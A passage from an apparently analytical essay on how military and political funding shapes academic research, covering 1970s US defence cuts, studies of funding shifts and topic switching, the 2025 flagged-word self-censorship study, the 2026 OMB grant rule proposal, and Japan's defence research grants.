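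Some of the research continued elsewhere. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, a critics' account, describes military work moving out of universities for a time. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, in 1973. The institute and the laboratory both continued as independent organisations. Giving up such a laboratory can reduce a university's military funding by millions of dollars while the engineers continue the same work.

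Gross and colleagues nevertheless find that, after the cuts, American universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists with DoD funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent. Across the economy, though, the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in related technologies, and the United States lost some of its lead in fields the department had driven.

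The comparison with peers matters because academic science was heading for a shortage of jobs anyway. American universities awarded about 500 physics PhDs in 1960 and some 1,600 in 1970, according to a history published by Optica, the professional society for optics. Even with steady funding, universities could hardly have kept hiring fast enough to absorb them. Physics Today describes a crash that lasted 15 years, worse than the one during the Great Depression, with young scientists leaving "in droves". Many of them would presumably have left regardless of who funded their research. But scientists of the same age without DoD money faced the same shortage, so the shortage can't easily explain why DoD-funded scientists left more often. A better explanation might be that they had more job options outside universities, if military money had gone mostly to subjects that companies also wanted,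 such as electronics.

The cuts also affected the military. Fewer PhDs went to work in the defence industry. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science became more common at first but declined over the long run. This may be because scientists moved to defence companies, which benefited from their knowledge for some years until there were too few newly trained people to replace them.

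Something similar happened on a small scale in the 1950s. After an earlier round of cuts, Boston University closed an optics laboratory it had inherited from Harvard, and in 1957 former members of the group became the core of a new company, the Itek Corporation. Itek later made cameras for American spy satellites. A record of university research alone would show military optics disappearing from Boston, although the people who had worked on it were becoming more useful to the military.

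### When private money replaces federal money

The 1970s cuts affected so many people at once that it is hard to find anyone unaffected to compare them with. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by studying smaller cuts that each hit one narrow field. Their opening example is from computer science, where DARPA cut its budget for university research by 43% in 2004, from $214 million to $123 million, and cited the growth of corporate funding as one reason. Some language researchers remember DARPA starting to demand measurable progress every year during the same period.

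The study combines grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017 with tax records, patents and publications. The grant records cover everyone paid from a grant, including students and support staff, and the main analysis includes about 18,000 people. Babina and colleagues looked for federal programmes, each tied to a particular field, whose total funding temporarily fell by at least 40%. They then compared researchers who already worked in those fields with researchers whose fields never had such a cut.

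The estimated effect of a cut is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the cut. Babina and colleagues found no sign that the groups had been diverging before the cuts.

| Outcome for a researcher | Effect of a large federal cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | Fell by 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | Rose by 29% |
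| Number of publications | Fell by about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Fell by about 80% of the average rate |

The lost publications were mostly more basic and more cited, while the additional patents were cited less than usual. These effects came from researchers who had no recent award when the cut happened and so would soon have needed new money. This makes it more likely that the cut caused the effects.

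Babina and colleagues think the change of funder matters more than the drop in funding, because a drop in productivity alone should have reduced patents too. Private money partly replaced the federal money, and the results became less open. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, whereas the contracts the team examined between companies and universities gave the company broad rights over what the research produced. When a private firm owned one of the patents, that firm had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

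This study comes closer than any other evidence so far to showing that a change in funding alters what individual academics produce. It follows the same people before and after a cut, so newcomers with different interests can't explain the results.

But the study covers programmes from across the federal government, including research on heart disease and agriculture, rather than military funding specifically. Its publications come from PubMed, a database that mainly covers medicine and biology, so it would miss much of any fall in computer scientists' publications after 2004. DARPA's cut illustrates the problem, but the study does not estimate its effect separately.

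The findings may not apply to the 1970s either. Private funding of university research was less developed before 1980, when Congress made it much easier for universities to own and license patents on federally funded inventions. Many of the physicists who lost military money in 1971 had no company offering to replace it, which may be why so many of them left.

### What a cut can show about topics

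When a funder leaves, its subjects usually shrink, but this can happen without anyone changing topic, so the decline alone doesn't show that the funder had been keeping researchers on those subjects. Suppose a physics department has 100 researchers, 60 of whom work on microwave devices with military money. If the military leaves and 30 of the 60 take jobs in industry, microwave research falls from 60% of the department to 43% (30 of the remaining 70). This sorting in reverse could account for much of what Gross and colleagues describe, as far as anyone can tell from their main findings.

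The 30 who stay are more informative. Perhaps 10 of them take up a new question, such as how stars form, but we can't tell from their list of papers which funder redirected them. They may have wanted to study stars all along and worked on microwaves only because the Navy paid for it, in which case the military had redirected them. Or they may have liked microwaves and moved to astronomy because the NSF had money for it, in which case the civilian funder redirected them.

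Their earlier work might help to decide between the two. A physicist who wrote a thesis on stars in 1948, spent 20 years on microwaves and went back to stars in 1972 would look like a case of military redirection. But by 1970 most of the physicists at risk had trained during the boom, often on military money, and had no earlier interests to return to. The study by Babina and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. The shift away from basic papers shows that the kind of research changed, but a biologist could publish fewer basic papers while still working on the same protein.

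The military applied the Mansfield Amendment inconsistently, which could help show how losing military money affected scientists. Navy reviewers first approved and later rejected at least 42 physics projects, and Army headquarters kept half of the projects that its field offices had rejected. The projects that kept their funding were probably quite similar to those that lost it. Anyone who could find the scientists' names in the archives could follow both groups through the 1970s and see whether those who lost funding changed their research questions, found another sponsor or left science.

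The services dropped work on the theory of curved surfaces and spaces, which mathematicians had pursued for years at the military's expense, because reviewers could find no military function for it. In cases like this, the military had clearly not forced academics to be useful. This supports Kevles's side of the argument, but only for the small share of projects that failed the review. The other 93% passed, either because they served a military purpose or because somebody had written a persuasive case that they did.

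### Was less military influence worth the cost?

For critics of military research, some of the effects that Gross and colleagues present as losses were the aim of the protests. If fewer PhDs joined the defence industry, fewer people were designing weapons for a war that the critics considered criminal. A count of papers and patents can't settle whether that was good, and it leaves out whatever universities gained from having less secret work on campus.

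The critics also hoped that scientists would turn to neglected problems once the military's money had gone, and here the record is worse. Cutting the navy's spending on sonar does not automatically provide money for research on whales or public health. Congress understood this when it called for a larger NSF. The government's 1971 budget request included more money for the NSF to take over good projects that the DoD and similar agencies had dropped, which the GAO thought was sensible. But civilian agencies probably did not replace all of the military's money, since the number of scientists, PhDs and papers fell.

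The cuts don't seem to have weakened military technology at first, since defence patents initially rose. Students had marched against weapons research in 1969, but some of the physicists who left campus went on to do more of it at companies. If the pattern Babina and colleagues found also holds for military money, an academic who loses a DoD grant today may well end up with a corporate sponsor that wants to own the results.

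These are arguments against removing the money without replacing it. They are much weaker against giving civilian agencies control of the same amount, which Mansfield's allies in Congress partly wanted. We can't tell from the 1970s how that would have worked, because too little money was transferred. Pentagon money began returning to campuses around 1980, and Science for the People was soon writing about a resurgence of militarism there.

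## How researchers respond to narrow calls and political signals

When the US military withdrew its money from universities in the 1970s, scientists lost funding whether or not they shared its priorities. A funder that wants academics to study a particular subject usually uses a less drastic method. It can offer money for the subject, specify the work it wants in a call, or leave researchers to guess what it would like to see. Economists have studied all three, mostly outside defence.

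### The price of a new topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch to a requested subject in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics, but the NIH also calls for proposals on subjects it has chosen. Myers examined how scientists' responses to these calls depended on the money available and on how close the subject was to their earlier work.

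The measure is easiest to understand as a price, shown here with invented figures. A grant's expected award is its size multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose a scientist would be equally willing to apply for a grant on a familiar subject with an expected award of $200,000 and one on a less familiar subject with an expected award of $350,000. The price of moving the scientist from the first subject to the second is then $150,000. If one applicant in five wins, the funder has to raise the grant from $1 million to $1.75 million to get the scientist to apply for the less familiar subject.

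Myers found that scientists needed a large amount of expected funding to change direction even slightly. However, targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

If moving to a new field is this expensive, most researchers who answer a narrow call will probably already be close to its subject. AiTASHA, the project on intelligence analysis, had about £125,000 a year for each of its five institutions. That is not much for starting again in a new field, but it may be plenty for applying existing methods to satellite images.

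Changing topic may also be cheaper in AI than in medicine. A biologist who switches to a different disease might need new animals, samples and equipment, while a computer scientist can sometimes move from X-rays to satellite images with much of the same software. Myers's estimate of the funding needed to get researchers to change topic therefore can't be applied directly to military AI.

### The pivot penalty

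One reason researchers want so much money to move may be that their work tends to have less influence afterwards. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The pivot penalty in research*, using millions of papers and patents. They compared the journals that each new paper cited with the journals that its author had cited before. The size of a pivot is

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are lists of how often the earlier papers and the new paper cite each journal. A pivot of 0 means that the author cited the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means that the two lists have no journals in common.

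Here is an invented example that treats each group of journals as one journal.

| Journals cited | Earlier papers | New paper |
|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | 30 | 0 |
| Machine learning | 40 | 40 |
| Satellite imaging | 0 | 30 |

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1,600. Each list has a length of 50, so the similarity is 1,600 / (50 × 50), or 0.64, and the pivot is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. The researcher has changed the use of the technology but kept much of the method.

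Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers who are already struggling might be more likely to change topic, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. To test this, Hill and colleagues studied events that pushed researchers out of a subject or pulled them into one. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic gave scientists in many fields a sudden reason to study the virus. Those who moved further still fared worse, so the pattern is unlikely to be due entirely to weaker researchers choosing to move.

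Research can be useful to its funder even if it is cited less. A navy might value a paper that only 12 people read, if they include the people who design its sonar. But an academic who needs citations to get promoted has a reason to refuse the navy's money, or to take it and stay close to their old topic.

The pivot measure could also help detect relabelling, because a researcher who takes up a new question usually has to read and cite different work. If a project's abstract became much more military while its reference list hardly changed, relabelling would be the more likely explanation. The test would miss some real changes, since a team that switched from finding tumours to finding tanks could still cite the same machine learning papers.

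### Larger and longer grants

Funders can also try to influence research by changing the size or length of grants without naming a subject. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this by surveying professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant of randomly varied size and length and asked how it would change their research. One possible answer was to pursue projects less related to their current work.

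Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, about 15% to 30%, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors were more likely to expand their existing work with larger grants and to explore with smaller ones. Longer grants encouraged riskier projects only among tenured professors.

Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant has more effect on who applies for it than on what the winners do. The professors they surveyed could spend the hypothetical money on any project, though, so the survey doesn't show what would happen if a funder required a particular subject. People may also behave differently when the grant is real and their laboratory is about to run out of money.

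### Asking for a technology or asking for ideas

A funder that has chosen a broad subject still has to decide how precisely to specify the work. The US Air Force made it possible to test the effect of this choice by running two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In the conventional competitions it asked for a particular technology, while in the open ones companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

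*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021; final version 2025) estimated how winning each kind of award affected a company. It compared companies whose proposals scored just above the cutoff for an award with those that scored just below it. A point or two in an evaluator's score probably reflects very little difference in quality, so the two groups should be similar apart from the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because stronger companies are more likely to win and to do well afterwards.

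Howell and colleagues essentially compared companies that narrowly won a competition with companies that narrowly lost, adjusting for how outcomes vary with the score. In an invented example, 100 companies narrowly win an open competition and 100 narrowly lose. If 14 of the winners and eight of the losers later sell a technology to the armed forces, the award raised the chance of a sale by six percentage points. If nine companies in each group do so after a conventional competition, that award had no effect.

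They found that open awards increased commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards did neither, although they made companies more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Officials therefore seem to have got less new technology when they specified the technology than when they let companies choose it.

Open competitions also attracted different companies, including less established ones. This could explain part of the gap, because a small award might do more for a new company than for one that depends on government research contracts. Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness mattered even apart from this difference in applicants. The score comparison alone can't show this, because it makes winners and losers similar within each kind of competition but doesn't make companies in open competitions similar to those in conventional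 ones.

These findings may not carry over to universities, for several reasons. A company that builds a sensor to the Air Force's specifications may end up with a product that nobody else wants, whereas an academic who studies a specified topic can still publish the results and use them in later work. University calls, such as MURI's, are also often less specific. Howell and colleagues looked at innovation and sales, which don't show whether a company changed its line of research.

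The finding about repeat awards seems more likely to apply to academics. A research group that has learned what a programme's officials like will have an advantage in the next competition, and may become reluctant to change subject. Repeat winners are common among academics too, but only a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed the first grant would show whether winning it helped them win the second.

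### The list of flagged words

Early in 2025 the US government signalled to researchers unusually clearly what it did not want. In January it began screening federal research grants under executive orders against diversity programmes and what it called gender ideology. In February journalists reported that agencies, including the NSF, were checking documents and grant applications for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis".

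The published list was unofficial, and using a word on it did not automatically end a grant. But the threat was serious, since the NSF had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026.

In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) tested whether economists responded. Economists often post working papers before journals review them, so changes in their writing appear sooner than in most fields. The team collected 28,081 papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026. Its main comparison uses the 15,022 from American universities.

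Rohner and colleagues split these universities at the median by what share of their research spending came from the federal government. They classed a paper as highly exposed to federal funding if at least half of its authors worked at universities above the median. This gave 7,621 highly exposed papers and 7,401 others.

Many of the 197 listed terms have harmless meanings in economics. "Equity" can mean shares in a company, and "bias" can mean a statistical error. The team used a language model to decide whether each word in an abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. The classification seems to work fairly well. 35% of the papers it placed under gender had the standard subject code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers.

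The estimate is the change among highly exposed papers minus the change among the rest. In an invented example, if the share using flagged words in the sensitive sense fell from 12% to 10% in the first group and rose from 12% to 12.5% in the second, the estimate would be a fall of 2.5 percentage points. Rohner and colleagues found a fall of that size when they compared the average yearly gap between the two groups before 2025 with the gap afterwards. A simpler comparison of the two periods gives a fall of 2.7 points.

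| Comparison | Change in use of flagged words, in percentage points | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed and other US papers, average yearly gap | −2.5 | 0.052 |
| Highly exposed and other US papers, two periods | −2.7 | 0.025 |
| Highly exposed US papers and UK papers | −3.0 | 0.068 |
| US authors, by the universities of each paper's team | −2.7 | 0.047 |
| US authors, by their own university | −1.2 | 0.221 |

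About 11% of papers in the collection used flagged words in this sense, so a fall of 2.5 percentage points is large. If the American rate was similar, roughly a quarter of such papers at the more exposed universities either lost the words or never appeared. The rate at less exposed American universities did not change relative to the British rate, which suggests that dependence on federal money caused the fall.

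The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the fall suggests. Some p values are just above the conventional limit of 0.05 and others just below it. When the team randomly reassigned the "highly exposed" label among universities 100,000 times, about 4.5% of the reassignments produced a difference as large as the real one. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which universities fell above the median, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

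### Did individual economists change?

The weakest result in the table is the most relevant to redirection. When Rohner and colleagues followed the same authors over time and classified them by the university where each worked before 2025, the fall was only 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Rohner and colleagues therefore don't clearly show that economists at heavily dependent universities changed more than economists elsewhere in the United States.

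The result is stronger when papers are classified according to who wrote them. The same person used fewer flagged words when working with a team mostly from highly exposed universities. But authors choose their teams, so an economist might still have written about the gender pay gap in 2025, but with colleagues at less exposed universities. The topic would then have moved between teams while the economist's research agenda stayed the same. The study found no general shift of authors away from exposed universities, though this doesn't rule out a shift for sensitive papers alone.

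When authors are classified by their own university, those at highly exposed American universities cut their use of the words by 3.4 points relative to British authors (p = 0.012). The estimated cut at less exposed American universities is 2.3 points, but this is too imprecise to show whether authors there cut back at all. If economists across the United States became more cautious, a comparison between American universities would miss part of the effect.

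### Fewer words or fewer studies

Economists could have dropped the words while continuing the same research, or stopped studying the subjects. To find out which, Rohner and colleagues separated papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment from papers that only touched on those subjects. The first group accounted for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point fall, or about half. Neither group's fall is statistically significant by itself.

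This makes it less likely that economists only removed passing mentions, but it doesn't prove that they stopped studying the topics. The count includes a paper only if its abstract contains a flagged word. If an author removed every flagged word from the abstract but left the study unchanged, the count would fall by as much as if the paper had never been written.

The team therefore had the language model judge each abstract's topic without using the list. This added little for gender and race, because 85% of earlier papers on these topics contained a flagged word. A study of women's wages, for example, is hard to describe without the word "women". Only 25% of earlier papers on the environment contained a flagged word, so word use and topic could change separately. Use of the listed environmental words fell by 1.0 point (p = 0.061), while the share of papers about the environment hardly changed.

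The environmental result looks like relabelling. An author could have replaced "climate crisis", which was on the list, with "climate change", which was not. However, only 44 highly exposed papers from 2025 onwards used a listed word in an environmental sense, so a few authors could have affected the result.

### Why the response spread beyond federal grants

The fall remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded every paper that acknowledged money from a federal agency, so it wasn't confined to work that the government paid for. Economists get little of this money. Of the American papers, 17.7% acknowledged any federal funding, and 6.5% acknowledged funding from the NSF. The national survey recorded no federally funded economics research at more than half of the universities.

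The government also had no direct control over the content of these working papers. Rohner and colleagues therefore think self-censorship explains the result better than cancelled grants do. An economist with no federal grant might want one later, or might worry about causing trouble for medical school colleagues who depend on the NIH.

Universities may have applied pressure themselves. Many closed diversity offices or removed related language from their websites, and some may have privately advised staff to be careful. Accounting for the publicly documented actions hardly changed the estimate, but those records would not include private advice.

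The share of a university's research money that came from the government predicted the fall, but the amount did not, as one would expect if people respond to how badly losing the money would hurt their institution. A university that gets $50 million of its $60 million research budget from the government has more reason to worry than one that gets $200 million of its $800 million.

The team found no evidence that junior economists reacted more strongly than senior ones, and no clear difference between men and women. Junior academics have less job security, which might make them more cautious, but those who work on gender or race may also be more committed to the subject.

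All of this evidence concerns civilian topics and political pressure, not defence partners. Department of Defense money counts towards a university's federal share, but the study doesn't separate it from medical or other civilian money. The signal was also a warning to avoid certain subjects. Defence partners more often invite researchers to take up a subject, and if it is unfamiliar, that takes much more work than deleting a word.

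### The 2026 proposal to change federal grant rules

The administration has since proposed making political priorities part of the general rules for grants. *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published on 29 May, would rewrite the common grant rules that federal agencies use, including the NSF and the Department of Defense. The same proposal would restrict foreign collaboration across the government.

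The proposed rule would affect a grant at three stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

| Stage | Existing common rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a programme | No requirement to follow the administration's priorities | Goals must be "aligned with administration policies and priorities" |
| Choosing projects | Merit review, often by subject experts | Senior appointees also check awards against agency priorities and the national interest |
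| After the award | An agency may end a grant that no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | An agency may end or suspend a grant when it decides that this is in its own interest |

At the second stage, awards "must, where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", a condition already in the Department of War's funding call for historically Black and tribal colleges. The proposal would put this condition into government-wide regulations, and agencies would automatically adopt any later changes OMB made to them.

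How closely this would tie awards to the president's priorities depends on how officials read the words "where applicable". One official could apply the test only to subjects on which the president has a stated policy, and so not apply it to a project on soil fungi. Another could reject the same project because it advances no priority. The appointees must also stay within the law, so they could not spend money that Congress had set aside for cancer research on building drones, but they could favour some kinds of cancer research over others.

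The change in project selection would probably affect the NSF more than defence agencies, which already judge proposals partly on military relevance. However, the military usually still needs better sonar after an election, whereas a president's priorities may change. A five-year project could begin under one set of priorities and end under another, and the wider power to cancel grants would make that riskier.

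OMB argues that officials need this control because earlier grants promoted a "woke" agenda that most Americans did not share. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report that found that 27% of new NSF grants that year went to diversity initiatives and other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. The report's list of keywords includes 130 of the 197 terms that Rohner and colleagues studied.

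A more than ninetyfold rise in three years is hard to reconcile with how hard it is for researchers to change topic. Many of the applicants had probably added wording about diversity because they thought the previous administration wanted it. If so, the figure partly measures relabelling. OMB could fairly reply that the previous administration was putting political pressure on researchers too.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that all Senate Democrats called for the whole proposal to be withdrawn, and that Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked for several sections to be withdrawn.

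Some opponents want the government to direct research more firmly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, would shift money towards physics, engineering, life sciences and computing to help the United States compete with China. It also agrees with the administration that science funding had overemphasised diversity. But in its *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance*, ITIF objects to officials' "near-unfettered ability" to end research projects, with no right of appeal.

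ITIF's position is more coherent than it may sound. If a government announces that it will spend more on engineering, researchers can decide whether to apply. If the government can also cancel any project when its interests change, they have less reason to start long projects, even on subjects it currently favours.

A funding law signed on 2 September blocks the OMB rule until after 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). As of early December, none of the pending funding bills would extend the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

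According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the NSF removed provisions from its draft guidance that rested only on OMB's proposal, while other agencies were still adopting parts of the proposal. If these differences last, researchers could compare scientists who depend on the NSF with similar scientists who depend on an agency that adopted the stricter terms. They would need to start measuring before the rules changed, because the flagged-word results suggest that people may react to a threatened rule before anyone enforces it.

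### Money, specification and anticipation

The evidence that money influences what scientists study is the most convincing. Scientists respond to funding for a requested subject, but getting them to move far from their existing work is expensive. A defence ministry with a modest budget will probably attract mostly researchers who already work on similar subjects, plus a few who change direction slightly. It could still change a country's research agenda by choosing which existing researchers to fund, or by paying for doctoral students.

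Howell and colleagues show that specifying a technology can affect what a funder gets from companies. Nobody has shown with a comparable method that a narrower military call changes what academics study. Researchers might test this by comparing MURI with the Vannevar Bush fellowships, which give applicants more freedom to choose their subjects.

Anticipating a funder's reaction has been shown to change what economists write, at least when the funder is hostile and their universities have a lot to lose. Whether it also changes what they study is less certain because, much as with the Estonian project texts, it is hard to separate new research from new wording. The funder spends almost nothing when researchers anticipate its wishes, and they can respond just by editing an abstract, so relabelling is likely to be the first result. Some may also quietly drop a project, which would leave no grant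 or paper to count.

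## Limits on military research in Japan, Germany and the European Union

Some American economists seem to have avoided subjects that they thought a funder disliked. In Japan, scientists' own representatives asked them to avoid military funding altogether, and for years most universities did. Germany and the European Union also kept much of their civilian research separate from defence. Research in these places might show what academics study when military money is scarce, although all three have been relaxing their limits.

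### Japan's three statements

The Science Council of Japan dates from 1949. In 2017 its 210 members represented about 840,000 researchers, according to The Japan Times (2017). Its founders remembered Japanese scientists' wartime work on poison gas, biological weapons and atomic bombs, and their experiments on people, as the historian Tadaaki Kimoto describes.

In 1950 the Science Council of Japan declared that scientists would never take part in research for "war". In 1967, after it emerged that the US military had helped to pay for an international physics conference in Japan, the council issued a second statement, which rejected research for "military purposes" rather than "war". *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) gives the original wording of both statements.

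The second wording is broader. Japan's armed forces officially exist for self-defence, so a chemist might think a better gas mask has a military purpose but is not for war. Takashi Onishi, the council's president during the next dispute, thought research for self-defence could be acceptable.

That dispute began in 2015, when the defence ministry opened a grant scheme for universities, public institutes and companies. The Science Council of Japan replied with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirms the two earlier statements. The council objected that defence officials, rather than outside experts, managed the projects, and called for more money for civilian research. Atsushi Sugita, who led the council's committee on the subject, told reporters that lifting the ban could be taken as permission for purposes that might become uncontrollable, according to The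 Japan Times.

None of the three statements was legally binding. In 2017 the council asked each university to set up a system for reviewing whether proposals for this funding were technically and ethically appropriate, so a university could follow the advice and still apply.

### How the grant scheme works

The ministry's procurement arm, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, chooses the themes, and researchers propose their own projects within them. The agency's guide for applicants, *公募要領 説明資料* (2026), lists 23 themes. The first is AI, and others include controlling several drones at once, hypersonic flight and medicine. The largest projects can receive up to ¥2 billion over five years.

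Outside experts, such as university professors, choose which proposals to fund. They consider how well a proposal fits its theme, but the agency says possible uses in defence equipment are not a criterion. In this respect the scheme is less military than the American MURI programme. The Japanese agency also promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. A scientist from the agency advises each project but may not make researchers change their plans. Outside experts usually review the longer projects in the third year, and can recommend cutting the funding or stopping the work.

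However, the ministry states in its leaflet on the scheme that it excludes research that only seeks truth, and that the aim is to secure Japan's technological superiority over the long term.

The agency's guide gives the figures up to 2025. Those for 2026 come from an editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, *大学と軍事研究* (2026), and from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Kyodo report (2026).

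| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | University awards | All awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 | 14 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 | 20 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 3 | 21 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 | 21 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 5 | 23 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 | 24 |
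| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 | 47 |

"Other applications" are those from companies and public research institutes. The scheme's whole 2026 budget is worth less than $100 million, under a hundredth of what American universities spend in Department of Defense funding each year.

### Did the 2017 statement keep universities away?

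University applications fell from 58 in 2015 to nine in 2019, but most of the fall came in 2016, before the statement. Applications from companies and institutes fell by 59% that year, compared with 60% for universities, so academic ethics probably had little to do with the 2016 drop. Only nine of the 109 applicants had won funding in the first year, which may have put people off.

The figures after 2016 are better evidence that something kept academics away from the scheme. In 2017 the budget rose eighteenfold, and applications from companies and institutes almost quadrupled, from 21 to 82. Universities sent 22, one fewer than the year before. In 2019 companies and institutes sent 92 applications and universities sent nine. If university applications had grown at the same rate as the others after 2016, there would have been about 100 of them in 2019.

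The statement is an obvious explanation for the fall in university applications, but other factors contributed. The council had already been debating the issue in public, and some universities adopted their own bans. Part of the new money also went to very large projects, which companies may have been better placed to run. The council had addressed its statement to research institutes as well as universities, yet applications from public institutes rose from 11 in 2016 to 33 in 2019. Given these figures, I think the universities' own rules and the prospect of protests by staff and students mattered more than the council's authority.

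The boycott had much less effect on who received funding. Universities won nine awards in the scheme's first two years and 14 in the five years from 2018 to 2022. They submitted few applications in the later period, but about a quarter succeeded. The academics who still applied presumably had strong proposals and no objection to the funder.

### Why the applications came back

University applications rose about 26-fold, from 11 in 2022 to 291 in 2026, while other applications tripled. The budget grew by only about a quarter, so the scheme's own money explains little of the rise.

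Financial pressure on the universities explains more of the rise in applications. The government has cut its grants to national universities since it turned them into corporations in 2004, according to the Shinano Mainichi editorial, which describes the defence scheme as the end of a siege by starvation. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with geopolitical instability. But the cuts began nearly twenty years before applications started to rise, so they can't explain the timing by themselves.

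The Science Council had become less firm by then. According to an October 2026 report by the Russian outlet Vesti, Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University told the South China Morning Post that the council had taken a more balanced view of dual-use technology since 2022. A defence official quoted in the Kyodo report gave another explanation, that the ministry had worked hard to publicise the scheme.

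In 2025 the ministry also added a subsidy for researchers' own projects alongside its existing contracts. Equipment bought with the subsidy belongs to the researcher's institution, while equipment bought under a contract normally goes back to the ministry when the contract ends. Private companies can't apply for the subsidy. It accounted for 14 of the 47 awards in 2026.

That year the ministry added medicine as a theme, including trauma care, infectious disease and post-traumatic stress. It became the largest theme, with 11 awards. If universities won all 11, they won 19 in all other subjects combined, one fewer than in 2025. The record number of university awards might therefore be due more to medical researchers joining than to engineers changing their minds.

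The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, welcomed the results as proof that academics' attitude to defence had "clearly changed", according to J-CAST News (2026). Attitudes may well have changed, but doctors who have just become eligible for a grant could apply without any change in attitude.

Eleven universities, including Nagoya, Osaka, Keio and Shinshu, won awards for the first time in 2026. Shinshu had barred its staff from applying because the military might use their results. It lifted the ban in November 2025 and won three awards in October 2026, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Applications had closed on 20 May, six months after the ban ended. A team could hardly have entered a new field and written a winning proposal in that time, so the Shinshu researchers were probably already working on gas storage. This is sorting, in which funders select researchers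 who already do the work they want, and the university's ban had prevented it.

The reviews the council recommended in 2017 remain at some universities as a step in the paperwork. Nagoya University's *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026), a notice to staff, tells anyone who wants to take part to contact the research safety office about three weeks ahead. Shinshu says it reviewed its applications strictly, but the editorial complains that the procedure is unclear.

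### The reform of the Science Council

In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars whom the council had nominated as members. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a state body into a corporation, with auditors whom the prime minister appoints, and the new body replaced the old one in October 2026. The government argued that a council outside the state would be more independent. The Shinano Mainichi editorial argues that the change gives the government more room to interfere, and that universities began applying for defence funding as the council's support for resisting it weakened.

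The legal change came too late to cause most of the rise in applications. Universities sent 123 applications for 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2024, but the deadline was 21 May, before parliament had passed the law. Applications for 2026 closed before the new body existed. Years of political pressure on the council may, however, have made its 2017 statement easier to ignore.

Government policy has moved in the same direction. The national science plan of March 2026 calls science and technology an "indispensable foundation" for national security goals, quoted in Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper (May 2026). In November Akahata reported that the defence ministry plans a second scheme from 2027, in which the ministry would set the problem, universities would do the early research, and companies would develop the results until the military could use them. The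 ministry also wants to set up defence research institutes inside universities, modelled on the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Only people with a security clearance could enter the institutes. They would work on AI and space technology, according to a China.com summary of a Nikkei report.

Akahata strongly opposes these plans, which still need funding in next year's budget. If they go ahead, Japan will have two schemes run by the same ministry for the same universities, one in which academics propose the projects and one in which the ministry does. That would be a good setting for repeating Howell and colleagues' comparison of open and specified competitions for US Air Force suppliers.

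### Civil clauses in Germany

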